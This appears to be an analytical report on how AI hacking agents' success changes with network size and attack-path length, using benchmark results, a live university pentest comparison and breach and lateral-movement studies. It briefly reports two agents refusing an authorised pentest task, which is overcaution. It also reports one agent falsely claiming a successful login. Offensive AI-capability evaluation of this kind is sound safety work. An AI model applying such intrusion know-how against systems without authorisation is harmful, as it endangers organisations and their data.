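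Extra tokens may also help less when an agent has to search among distractors, because attacking a distractor gives it no clear feedback. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds, and that gains may be weaker when feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

### Size and length once a range is solved

A decline in success can't be measured on a range that an agent nearly always finishes. MHBench was already close to that point in 2025, when a model using Incalmo succeeded in 37 of its 40 networks. In April 2026, researchers reported running a newer AI attacker on three increasingly realistic groups of ranges: practice labs, MHBench and military-grade ranges. They concluded that such ranges offer less and less resistance when nothing in them reacts to the attack.

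Agents that always succeed can still differ in how much effort they need. Both GPT-6 models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours. On RangeBench, too, network size affected tool calls and time more than success. If AISI added 50 harmless hosts to Zero Energy and the agents still always succeeded, the extra hours and tokens would measure how much effort those hosts added.

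A perfect score on a small range also doesn't rule out a decline on a longer path. Twelve successes in 12 runs show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least 78%. An attack three times as long, with the same risk at each stage, would succeed 47% of the time if the true rate were 78%, and almost always if it were 99.9%. Twelve runs are too few to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

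AISI's results from May 2026 suggest that long network attacks were still somewhat difficult when long tasks with a single target no longer were. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's self-contained tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours, in every attempt and with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Its newer version failed in four of ten runs on The Last Ones with 40 times that budget. The range takes a human longer than the longest of those tasks, which takes 12 hours, so the extra length, the number of hosts or both could explain the gap.

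Active defence could make path length important again, even for very capable models. In the April experiments, the researchers added AI defenders that strengthened the network, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack. The attacker's success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario, and the defenders stopped it completely in several configurations. A smaller, specialised defender matched a leading model in several scenarios and detected the attacker ten times faster in a complex company network.

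Each hop gives a defender another chance to notice the attack. If the risk of discovery were 10% per hop and discovery ended the run, an attacker that made no mistakes would complete a three-hop path 73% of the time and a ten-hop path 35% of the time. A larger token budget wouldn't reduce that risk, and using the extra tokens for more scans and repeated attempts could increase it. Zero Energy had no team of people or AI systems responding to alarms, so the GPT-6 models could take as long as they needed to achieve their perfect record there.

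## Is a bigger real network harder or easier to break into?

Benchmarks such as RangeBench enlarge a network by adding hosts designed to be harmless. On a company's network, each new laptop, printer or server gives an intruder one more host to search, but it may also have a weakness, hold a password that works elsewhere or open a new route to something valuable. A benchmark that adds only harmless hosts can therefore show how size hinders an attacker but not how it helps.

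### More hosts, more chances

Suppose each host independently has a 1% chance of having a weakness the agent can exploit. The probability that a network of N hosts has at least one such weakness is then 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 39% for 50 hosts and 99% for 500.

The agent still has to find a weak host. If it has time to examine only 50 hosts, chosen at random, it has a 39% chance of finding a weak one, however large the network is. The chance of success also depends on the attacker's goal. The table compares three goals, assuming that one weak host in ten holds something valuable and, for the third goal, that the one host the agent wants is weak and the agent would recognise it.

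| Goal | Hosts examined | 50-host network | 500 hosts | 5,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weak host | All | 39% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Any weak host | 50 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Any weak host with something valuable | All | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Any weak host with something valuable | 50 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One particular host | All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One particular host | 50 | 100% | 10% | 1% |

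A larger network helps an attacker who would accept many different targets and can search widely, but hinders one who needs a particular target and has a limited budget. Real attackers fall somewhere between the "all" and "50" rows, because they can quickly scan every host with little effort and examine the promising ones first.

### When machines share a weakness

Hosts in a managed network aren't independent. An IT department puts the same software, settings and updates on hundreds of laptops, so either all of them have a given flaw or almost none do.

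Suppose the 500 hosts consist of ten groups of 50 identical machines, and each group has a 1% chance of a weakness. The average number of weak hosts is still five, but the chance that the network has any falls from 99% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. When a weakness exists, at least 50 hosts share it, so an intruder is less likely to get in but can go much further once inside. The chance of entry in this example depends on the number of different configurations, so one forgotten laboratory server raises it, while another 50 standard laptops do not.

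The university network that Lin and colleagues tested had several weaknesses that appeared on more than one machine. Testers found the same default password on more than one generation of Dell's remote-management controllers, which let administrators operate a server from a distance. They also found a series of Windows machines that anyone on the network could control through the same brand of remote-access device. One professional reported passwords that worked on several systems.

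The 1% in these examples is only an illustration. Lin and colleagues list weaknesses but not the share of hosts affected, so we can't take a measured rate from their results. The rate may also change with network size, since a large organisation can afford a better security team but has more old equipment to track.

### Equifax: one password file, 48 databases

The number of hosts in a network can matter little when access to one gives access to many others, as in the 2017 Equifax breach. According to the US House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), the company had failed to fix a known flaw in the web software of ACIS, a 1970s system. The attackers used web shells, small programs that let them control a web server remotely. They then found a file of passwords and used it to get into 48 databases unrelated to ACIS.

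Each of those databases was two hops away, as in the MHBench network modelled on the breach. If the same passwords had opened 480 databases, the path to each would still have been two hops long. But the attackers might have needed a separate search for each database if every password had been stored in a different place.

The attackers still had a lot of searching to do after they got in. They sent about 9,000 queries to the databases, an average of nearly 190 per database, and the attack lasted 76 days. More databases would have meant more queries, but also more data to steal. For an attacker who wanted a single record and didn't know which database held it, extra databases would only have added work.

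### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on 8,000 hosts

Lin and colleagues compared ten security professionals, six existing agents and two versions of their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, on a university network of about 8,000 hosts. The network is mostly Unix-based computers, with some Windows machines and internet-connected devices. The university scans it for known flaws every month and sets deadlines for fixing them.

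Each participant had a virtual machine with a private connection to the network and a student-level login. The professionals received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours of active testing. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten.

The agents were told to find and exploit as many vulnerabilities as possible anywhere in the network's 12 subnets. Each valid finding earned one to eight points for severity, plus points for technical difficulty. Participants lost some difficulty points if they confirmed a vulnerability without exploiting it.

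| Participant | Valid findings | Reports submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 11 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 5 | 19.4 |
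| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and 82% of its reports were valid. The GPT-5 version beat five professionals, but only 55% of its reports were valid. In one false report, the agent concluded that it had logged in because a page loaded normally, but the site had sent it back to the login page.

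Lin and colleagues compare the GPT-5 version's cost of about $18 an hour with $60 for a professional. The better-performing version, which placed second, cost $59 an hour.

The scaffold mattered much more on the university network than on single targets. On Cybench's standalone challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. One reason may be that ARTEMIS kept working for the full ten hours, whereas CyAgent stopped in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes.

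Incalmo's score of zero is more surprising, because it had succeeded in almost every MHBench network. On the live network it stalled during early reconnaissance, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid sequence of tasks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Incalmo could accept only the list of addresses and not the full instructions. Even so, a scaffold that does well on networks of 22 to 50 hosts can fail on a real one before it has attacked anything. Claude Code and MAPTA scored zero because they refused the task.

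### Finding weaknesses on a large network

The professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities in the network between them, but none of them found more than 13. Every professional found at least one critical vulnerability. Most of them found the same two vulnerabilities, and most of the rest were each found by only one or two people.

ARTEMIS had an advantage over the professionals because it could follow up many leads at once. It ran up to eight sub-agents in parallel, averaging just under three, and could start one as soon as a scan turned up something interesting. One of the best professionals noticed a vulnerable directory server and meant to return to it but never did. Both versions of ARTEMIS also got into an old Dell controller that none of the professionals got into, because modern browsers would not open its outdated web page and the agents worked from a command line.

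ARTEMIS also missed an easy finding because of that way of working. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through the remote-access device, which required using a graphical screen. ARTEMIS examined the device, reported some minor configuration problems and moved on.

Lin and colleagues then chose four vulnerabilities that ARTEMIS had missed and gave it hints about each. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, and one when told only which host to examine. Choosing the right host out of 8,000 was therefore only part of the problem in these trials. ARTEMIS often found a lesser flaw on the host and stopped looking for the serious one. Each vulnerability had just one trial at each level of hints, so the counts are rough.

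The study counted any weakness on any host as a success, and a large network makes that kind of success easier. It didn't test whether an agent could follow a long path to a named target. Some of the professionals moved from host to host with passwords they had found, and the best ones were more likely than ARTEMIS to build on a weakness after finding it. An agent that reports each flaw and moves on can collect many points under these rules, but it would never reach a database three hops away.

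The participants also faced less resistance than a real intruder would, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. Lin and colleagues had no smaller network for comparison, so their results can't show whether 8,000 hosts made the task easier or harder than 800 would have.

### How long are the routes through a real network?

Researchers can estimate path lengths by mapping a company's machines and linking any two where access to the first gives access to the second. In *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, Powell (2019) did this for a Windows network with 3,791 systems. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) mapped 15 months of logins between 2,327 machines at the storage company Dropbox.

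The table gives the longest of the shortest routes between pairs of connected machines. These studies count moves between machines and exclude the entry host, so a path of seven moves is eight hops.

| Map | Machines | What links two machines | Longest shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows network, local administrator accounts | 3,389 | An account on one has administrator rights on the other | 5 moves |
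| Same network, plus recent administrator logins | 3,601 | As above, or an administrator's login left usable credentials | 7 moves |
| Dropbox | 2,327 | Someone or something logged in from one to the other | 7 moves |

The Windows maps have fewer than 3,791 machines because Powell merged similar ones. At Dropbox, the average shortest route was 2.12 moves. Typical routes through these networks are therefore about as long as those in the small benchmarks, and RangeBench's three-hop chains aren't unrealistically short.

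A short average can mislead, however, because it covers only machines that have a route between them. In Powell's network, 35 machines held credentials of a Domain Administrator, an account with control over the whole Windows network. An intruder reusing credentials could reach only 16 of those machines, and only from about 230 others. More than 90% of the network had no such route to any of them.

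Ho and colleagues found something similar when they simulated attacks from the machines of 50 randomly chosen Dropbox users. In 37 cases, the attacker either couldn't reach a high-value server or had to make at least one unusual login to do so. One successful attack took two logins, and another took four.

Both maps only approximate what an attacker could do. Powell assumed that stealing a password always works and that nobody notices. Both maps leave out routes that depend on exploiting a software flaw, which is how the agents in most benchmarks move. They also combine logins from different times, seven days in Powell's case, so some routes may never have been complete at any one time.

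### More entry points for the same target

Extra machines can help an attacker reach even a named target by providing more places to start. In Powell's network, 78 of the 1,877 workstations were one move from a Domain Administrator's credentials. An attacker who tricked one randomly chosen employee into opening a malicious email would have about a 4% chance of landing on such a machine. With 20 random workstations, the chance of landing on at least one such machine would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

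If the company doubled in size and the share stayed at 4%, each captured workstation would be just as likely to be useful, and the attacker would have twice as many employees to try. But the 4% figure comes from one network on a few days, and Powell warns against generalizing from such numbers. Powell also identified seven machines that lay on an unusually large share of the shortest routes to a Domain Administrator's credentials, so securing them could close many routes at once.

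Administrators' login habits affected how many machines an intruder could reach far more than a few hundred extra hosts would. When Powell mapped only local administrator accounts, an intruder on an average machine could reach about three others. Adding the credentials that administrators had left behind by logging in raised the average to 373, although the number of machines was nearly the same.

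Security settings can have a large effect in the other direction. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon) studied an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. It looked for machines from which an intruder could start a large chain of attacks by using the credentials of whoever was logged in. The system suggested changes to permissions that would cut the number of such machines by 96% without making the organisation smaller.

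A safer network can have shorter paths. When Powell modelled a ban on remote logins by local accounts, the longest route fell from five moves to two because the ban broke the longer routes, and the machines at the far end could no longer be reached by those routes. Path length is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many machines have a path at all.

### Does the path grow with the number of hosts?

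Path length probably grows slowly with network size. If every captured machine gave access to ten new ones, an intruder could reach ten machines in one move, 100 in two and 1,000 in three, so a network ten times as large would add only one move. Real networks don't branch so evenly. A few central servers that almost every machine uses can keep routes short at any size, while strict separation between departments can make routes longer or remove them.

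Ho and colleagues expect a growing network to gain many short routes and few long ones, because most employees log straight into the server they need. They didn't test this by following Dropbox's network as it grew. Comparing the two mapped networks can't show whether they're right either. The longest route in each is seven moves, but the networks differ in size by less than a factor of two and their links represent different things.

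Another measurement problem is that hops don't always correspond to compromised hosts in studies of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, a 2022 paper, describes how the mapping tool BloodHound finds the shortest path to a Domain Administrator and counts its hops. One hop can be an account's membership of a group, which an attacker can use without capturing a machine. A path of five hops might therefore involve only two compromised hosts.

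Paths to powerful accounts seem to be common. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites a survey in which about 70% of users had at least one path to the most sensitive accounts and resources. That is far more than the share of machines with a route in Powell's network, but the survey covered other networks and counted users rather than machines. Ngo explains that permissions drift away from good practice as administrators make mistakes and log in where they shouldn't. Each error can create a shortcut, so a network may gain shorter paths as it grows and ages.

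Researchers have little real data to check this against. *D2M* (2020), a paper on defending networks against lateral movement, notes that investigators often uncover only part of an intrusion and that organisations frequently keep their reports secret. Maps of real permissions are also sensitive, so *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) uses artificial networks, some of them scaled up to ten times the default settings of the program that generates them. If paths grew longer in such a network, the program's rules for creating links might be the cause.

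The incidents that become public are also a biased sample. If short attacks succeed more often than long ones, the paths in successful breaches will be shorter on average than the paths in the networks as a whole. Equifax's two-hop path is shorter than the four-hop route in one of MHBench's 30-host networks, but we can't infer from it how long a typical path in a large company is.

An intruder may also take a longer path than the shortest one. Researchers calculate the shortest path from a complete map, but an agent that starts with one foothold may capture several useless hosts before it finds the right one. The number of hosts an agent captures could therefore rise with network size even if the shortest path stayed at three hops.

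## How can a small-network result be extrapolated to an enterprise?

RangeBench stops at three hops and about 50 hosts. The two company networks that Powell and Ho and colleagues mapped had 2,000 to 4,000 machines, and some of their routes were eight hops long. Applying a benchmark result to networks like those means assuming how success changes beyond the measured range. Several assumptions fit the existing data about equally well but lead to very different answers, so the calculations here are illustrations, not forecasts.

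### The same chance at every hop

Multiplying the first-hop success rate by the continuation rates gives end-to-end success, but a prediction for a longer path needs an assumption about the hops that nobody has measured. The simplest is that every later hop has the same continuation rate q. If s₁ is the first-hop success rate, this constant-rate model puts the share of runs that complete k hops at

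S(k) = s₁ × q^(k−1).

On RangeBench, Kimi-K3 completed the first hop in 73.8% of runs, and its continuation rate was about 0.87 at both later hops. If that rate stayed constant, the predicted ten-hop success rate would be 0.738 × 0.87⁹, or about 21%. The table shows the same calculation for all four models.

| Model | q | 3 hops, measured | 5 hops | 10 hops | Hops for success to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
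| Kimi-K3 | 0.87 | 55.7% | 42% | 21% | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.81 | 41.2% | 27% | 9% | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.79 | 36.2% | 23% | 7% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.73 | 23.5% | 12% | 2.5% | 2.2 |

Small differences in q, and small errors in measuring it, have a larger effect on longer paths. Kimi-K3 succeeds 2.4 times as often as Luna over three hops and about eight times as often over ten. If the 287 attack chains count as the independent observations, Kimi-K3's q could be from about 0.83 to 0.90, which puts its ten-hop success rate between 15% and 29% even if the extrapolation model is right.

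The model also needs a longer time limit than the one hour that Jiang and colleagues allowed in RangeBench. Kimi-K3's median run took 44.6 minutes over three hops. At that pace, ten hops would take about two and a half hours, so few runs could finish within an hour.

### What long AI tasks suggest

Researchers have debated the same assumption for long AI tasks in general. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure, or hazard, for every minute a human would need for the task. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance. If the agent completes half of all tasks that take a human h minutes, its success on a task of t minutes is

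S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

In a half-life model, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's success rate. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. If every hop took a human equally long, this model would be equivalent to a constant continuation rate per hop.

Ord used data from the research organisation METR, which had timed humans on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The half-life model predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those on which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were a sixth to a quarter as long. The agents were thus less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard would suggest, given their performance on medium-length ones.

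Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the exponent t/h becomes (t/h)^κ. When κ is 1, the curve is the same as the half-life model. A lower κ means that the measured hazard falls as tasks get longer. The κ values for the AI models clustered around 0.6. At 0.6, the agent with a one-hour half-life would complete about 9% of eight-hour tasks instead of 0.4%. The two curves agree at one hour, so the difference comes entirely from the extrapolation.

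### When easy and hard ranges are pooled

A falling hazard in pooled data can appear because the tasks differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in 2025, so it doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they work.

Suppose half the ranges in a benchmark have a continuation rate of 0.95 at every hop, the other half have a rate of 0.75, and the first-hop success rate is the same in both halves. The pooled continuation rate rises with depth, even though the rate within each range stays constant, because runs on the harder ranges drop out sooner.

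| Continuation | Pooled rate at this continuation | Share of runs still going | Share predicted from a constant 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.85 | 85% | 85% |
| 2nd | 0.86 | 73% | 72% |
| 5th | 0.89 | 51% | 44% |
| 9th | 0.92 | 35% | 23% |

A three-hop benchmark includes only the first two continuations, where the pooled rate looks nearly constant at 0.85 and then 0.86. An evaluator who applied the 0.85 rate to all nine continuations would predict that 23% of runs succeed, but 35% would, and 89% of those would be on easy ranges. The 35% figure would also poorly predict success on any particular network, since an agent would make all nine continuations 63% of the time on an easy range and 8% of the time on a hard one.

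Measuring the pooled curve more precisely doesn't solve this problem. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that many of the curves researchers fit to such data could come from tasks whose hazard falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works. Repeated runs of the same task help somewhat, because runs that tend to succeed or fail together are a sign that the tasks differ. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao finds no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the runs are evidence against both a constant and a falling hazard, under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether agents become less reliable or longer tasks are harder per minute. Zhao recommends testing the same task at several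 lengths to separate those explanations.

RangeBench comes close to such a test, because it scores each chain after one, two and three hops. Jiang and colleagues also collected two fully informed Kimi-K3 runs on every range, so their records could show whether some chains stop the agent every time. In the example with the two halves, the difference would be small over three hops. If two runs on the same range both got past the first hop, both would finish 57% of the time, compared with 54% if all the ranges were equally hard. Detecting that difference would take a few hundred ranges.

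*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, shows how much success can vary between tasks. Agents keep building on their own code, and an attempt counts as solved only if it earns full credit at every step. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but solved only 18.5% of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17.8% of its attempts. If all 69 tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 54% of them at least once in four attempts. It solved 24.6%, so its successes were concentrated in relatively few tasks. It solved 45.8% of attempts on tasks about making code faster, whereas no model exceeded 8.8% on tasks that required repeated upgrades. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average success rate doesn't show how the chance of success varies between tasks.

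### Three predictions from the same three hops

Mixed difficulty makes the constant-rate model underestimate success, but other effects could make it overestimate. An agent may run short of budget late in an attack, or build on its earlier mistakes, as the models did in Sinha and colleagues' addition task. The table compares three assumptions about Kimi-K3's success on later hops, each starting from its 73.8% success rate on the first.

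| Assumption | After 3 hops | After 10 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation rate of 0.87 throughout | 55.9% | 21% |
| 0.97 on half the ranges, 0.77 on the other half | 56.6% | 32% |
| 0.87 at first, then 2 points lower at each further hop | 54.6% | 9% |

All three come within about one percentage point of the measured 55.7%, a gap smaller than the sampling error. The RangeBench data are therefore consistent with all of them, although the highest ten-hop prediction is more than three times the lowest.

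The constant-rate model has the best support where all the steps are alike. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested AI models on families of uniform tasks and found that success fell by about the same proportion with each step. But the rate of decline depended almost as much on the type of task as on the AI model. The decline was steepest for a task in which one early wrong edit spoiled everything after it. A continuation rate of 0.87 may therefore apply only to hops like those in RangeBench, where the agent uses publicly known flaws that the test has identified for it.

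The rate also depends on the scaffold. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a scaffold that split the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, into single steps. The error rate per step stayed stable as the researchers added disks. However, each agent's instructions included the full strategy for the puzzle, and an intruder has no such strategy for an unfamiliar network.

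Another way to estimate success on a long path is to test each hop separately from a prepared foothold and multiply the success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a 2024 evaluation that applied this method to tasks outside network intrusion. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone, and the evaluators estimated the chance of completing the whole task at less than one in 2,700. But the states an agent reaches on its own may differ from the prepared ones, and the paper cites evidence that such estimates can be too low. This may be because an agent can skip a milestone, as the GPT-6 models did when a misconfigured router let them bypass Zero Energy's outer hosts.

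### From 50 hosts to 500

Extrapolating to an enterprise requires only a modest increase in path length, from three hops to perhaps eight, but a much larger increase in network size, since an enterprise can have a hundred times as many hosts as the largest RangeBench network.

Kimi-K3's success rate was 60.8% with about 7 hosts and 50.2% with about 50. The simplest curves through those two points are a straight line,

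S(N) = 60.8 − 0.247 × (N − 7),

and a logarithmic curve,

S(N) = 60.8 − 5.39 × ln(N/7),

where N is the number of hosts and S is a percentage. On the line, every added host costs the same fraction of a point. On the logarithmic curve, every doubling of the network costs 3.7 points.

| Hosts | Measured | Straight line | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 12 | 57.3% | 59.6% | 57.9% |
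| 31 | 53.9% | 54.9% | 52.8% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| 500 | – | 0% | 38% |
| 5,000 | – | 0% | 25% |

The straight line gives a success rate of zero at about 254 hosts, while the logarithmic curve gives 38% at 500. The logarithmic curve fits better at 12 hosts and about equally well at 31, but both come within 2.3 percentage points of every measured value, well within the sampling error. A third curve, in which each added host cuts the success rate by the same percentage, gives 7% at 500 hosts.

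The shape of the curve depends on how the agent works. If it inspects hosts one by one under a fixed time limit, every extra host takes some of that time, and success may fall roughly in a straight line. If it can dismiss most hosts in bulk after a quick scan, later hosts take less time and the logarithmic curve is more plausible.

The logarithmic prediction is uncertain even if success does fall logarithmically with network size. As calculated earlier, Kimi-K3's true loss between 7 and 50 hosts could be from 2.5 to 18.7 percentage points. If its success rate at 50 hosts is held at 50.2%, that range gives a predicted success rate of between 28% and 47% at 500 hosts. The prediction also depends on the model's starting success rate. GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K3 lost almost the same number of points in the test, but the logarithmic curve reaches zero at about 2,400 hosts for GPT-5.6-Luna and about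 550,000 for Kimi-K3.

Tool-call counts can be extrapolated in the same way. Kimi-K3's median count rose from 104 to 177, or about 1.7 calls per added host. At that rate, a 500-host network would take about 940 calls, or five hours at roughly 19 seconds per call. A logarithmic curve fits the four measured medians about as well but gives only about 260 calls. Either estimate could be too low, because the one-hour limit cut some runs short in the largest networks.

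A rule of thumb from simulated attacks also assumes that effort grows linearly. *DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sweeping a whole network takes one action per subnet, two per host and another 3.5 per sensitive host, including retries. For a network with 12 subnets, 83 hosts and 39 sensitive hosts, that comes to 314.5 actions. Two actions per host is close to Kimi-K3's 1.7 calls, although a simulator action isn't the same unit as a tool call. On a real network, one command can scan hundreds of addresses, so an agent that uses such scans well could need far fewer actions.

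These estimates also make the success curves harder to interpret. If a 500-host attack takes five hours, success could fall more steeply than the logarithmic curve predicts when the agent is limited to one hour, but might hardly fall at all when it has all five.

### A longer path in a larger network

An enterprise may have both more hosts and a longer attack path than the benchmark. Combining the two extrapolations requires another assumption about where in the attack the extra hosts reduce the agent's chance of success.

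When the network grew from 7 to 50 hosts, Kimi-K3 lost about 17% of its successes on a three-hop path. If the loss came entirely from the first hop, an eight-hop attack would also lose 17%. If it came equally from all three hops, each hop lost about 6%, and the losses would compound to about 40% over eight hops. The second case may be more realistic for an agent that has to search each new segment. Jiang and colleagues published only end-to-end success for each network size, so their results don't show which case is closer.

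### How a smooth curve can miss a sudden drop

Both extrapolations assume that success continues to change smoothly, but a turn limit can break that assumption. In the earlier example of a single vulnerable host, the agent had 300 turns, spent ten on each harmless host and needed 60 for the attack. It would succeed every time in networks of up to 25 hosts, so tests at 7, 12 and 25 hosts would show no effect of size. Yet it would succeed only half the time with 50 hosts and 5% of the time with 500.

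An early study of trained attackers, Schwartz's *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found a drop of this kind. Schwartz built a simulator in which a program learns to attack a network by trial and error. The program received a reward for capturing sensitive machines and a small penalty for each action. It had the layout of the network from the start, and it succeeded if it captured all the sensitive machines within 500 actions. Schwartz tested three learning methods on networks of 3 to 43 machines, in steps of five, with ten random configurations at each size.

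The best method performed consistently well up to 33 machines. Its success then fell rapidly, and at 43 machines it did worse than a program that chose its actions at random. Schwartz's discussion puts the start of this decline at 38 machines. The other two methods declined after 18. An evaluator who had tested the best method only up to 33 machines would have seen almost constant success and, by fitting a smooth curve to those results, would have predicted similar success at 43.

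This happened because the method stored what it learned in a table, with a separate value for each action in each state of the network. For every machine, the state included whether the attacker controlled it, whether the attacker could reach it, and whether each of five services was present, absent or unknown. That makes 2 × 2 × 3⁵ = 972 possible states for one machine, more than 900 million for three machines, and about 10¹²⁸ for 43. The program never met most of these states, and it couldn't apply what it had learned in one state to a similar one. Schwartz also gave it only two minutes of training at every network size, so it had less practice for each state as the network grew.

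A language model relies on general knowledge of software and networks rather than such a table, so another printer doesn't multiply the number of situations it has to learn separately. The drop between 33 and 43 machines therefore isn't evidence that language-model agents will fail at a similar size. They could still fail suddenly for other reasons, for example if the network's records no longer fit in the model's context or the search uses up the budget.

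Later studies with related simulators suggest that the network size at which trained attackers fail depends heavily on the learning method. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Becker, Reti and colleagues, 2024) used networks of only two to four machines. One method solved all the scenarios, while another failed at every stage of the experiment, even though the researchers tried more than 4,000 agents with different settings. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) used networks of five to eight hosts, and nearly every method did best with seven. The researchers trace this to their network generator, which put the seventh host in a predictable place. Anyone extrapolating from the results for five to seven hosts would have concluded that larger networks are easier to attack.

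A larger training budget doesn't always prevent success rates from falling as networks grow. In *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) trained attackers on networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts, with up to a billion training steps for the largest. Two standard methods did about equally well on the two smaller sizes but solved only about 15% and 37% of the 40-host networks. Besides being larger, the 40-host networks had 16 subnets instead of 7. The attacker also had to capture every sensitive host, and there were about twice as many of these as in the 16-host networks.

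The choice of training networks also had a large effect. Agents trained on randomly generated, densely connected networks solved about 19% of 26-host networks. Agents of the same design solved over 90% when the training procedure chose or adapted networks from which they still had much to learn.

Hassan and colleagues tested agents on networks of up to 86 hosts and found no collapse in performance when the network had no defences. Their agents, which represent the network as a graph, captured 32 to 37 of about 40 sensitive hosts. The researchers then added intrusion detection, unreliable scans, services that temporarily disappeared, and actions that timed out. Three of the four agents captured at most about two hosts when they faced all these difficulties from the start of training, but between 9 and 30 when the difficulties were introduced in stages. These large differences in success occurred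 with little change in network size.

### When an extrapolation can hold

Extrapolation is reasonable only if the enterprise resembles the test in every important respect except the one being extended. For example, the attacker must start with the same information. Kimi-K3's 55.7% applies to an attacker who already knows the targets, so an outsider with only an entry address should be compared with the 15.4% it scored when given only that address.

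Extrapolation also requires that the scaffold stay the same and still work on the larger network. Extrapolating from Incalmo's MHBench results would not have predicted its score of zero on the university network.

Defences have to remain comparable too. If each hop carried the 10% risk of discovery from the earlier example, Kimi-K3's 21% over ten hops would fall to about 7%.

Having more usable paths can raise an agent's chance of success. If a larger network offered three independent ten-hop paths, each with a 21% chance of success, an agent with enough time to try all three would succeed about 51% of the time.

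Finally, longer attack paths and larger networks need a larger budget. Kimi-K3 used about 35 tool calls per hop in the smallest networks, and about 1.7 more per run for each added host. By that estimate, an eight-hop attack on a 500-host network would take about 1,100 calls, or nearly six hours. Under the original one-hour limit, most runs would end long before the last hop, even if the agent had the skill to finish the attack.

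## What must a test vary and report to predict success in larger networks?

A better-designed test could replace many of those assumptions with measurements. RangeBench, which already varies network size, is a good starting point. A fuller test would add larger networks and vary what the agent knows, where it starts, how many routes lead to the objective and how long it can run.

### Network size and information

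Comparing network sizes at every information level, not only for agents that know their targets, would show how much a larger network hinders an agent that has to search. If a larger network reduces the uninformed agent's successes by a much larger percentage than the informed agent's, the difference is the effect of having to search for targets.

Evaluators should also add an information level that names only the target hosts. This level would show whether agents struggle more with finding the right machines or with breaking into them.

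A low success rate can hide the effect of network size. Kimi-K3's success rate is 15.4% when it is given only an entry address. If a larger network eliminated a sixth of those successes, the rate would fall by less than three points, which is too little to detect with a few hundred chains. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a similar problem with multi-host benchmarks, where success rates below 10% make it hard to tell agents apart. A success rate of 100% can also hide differences, as on the ranges that the newest models always finish. The test therefore needs a model that succeeds often, but not always, in the smallest network when given only an entry address.

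Testing one much larger network would be more useful than measuring success more precisely between 7 and 50 hosts. The curves fitted to Kimi-K3's results predict success rates from 0% to 38% at 500 hosts. With the existing 287 chains, even the most conservative margin of error for a single success rate is 8 percentage points, which is narrow enough to distinguish 0% from 38%.

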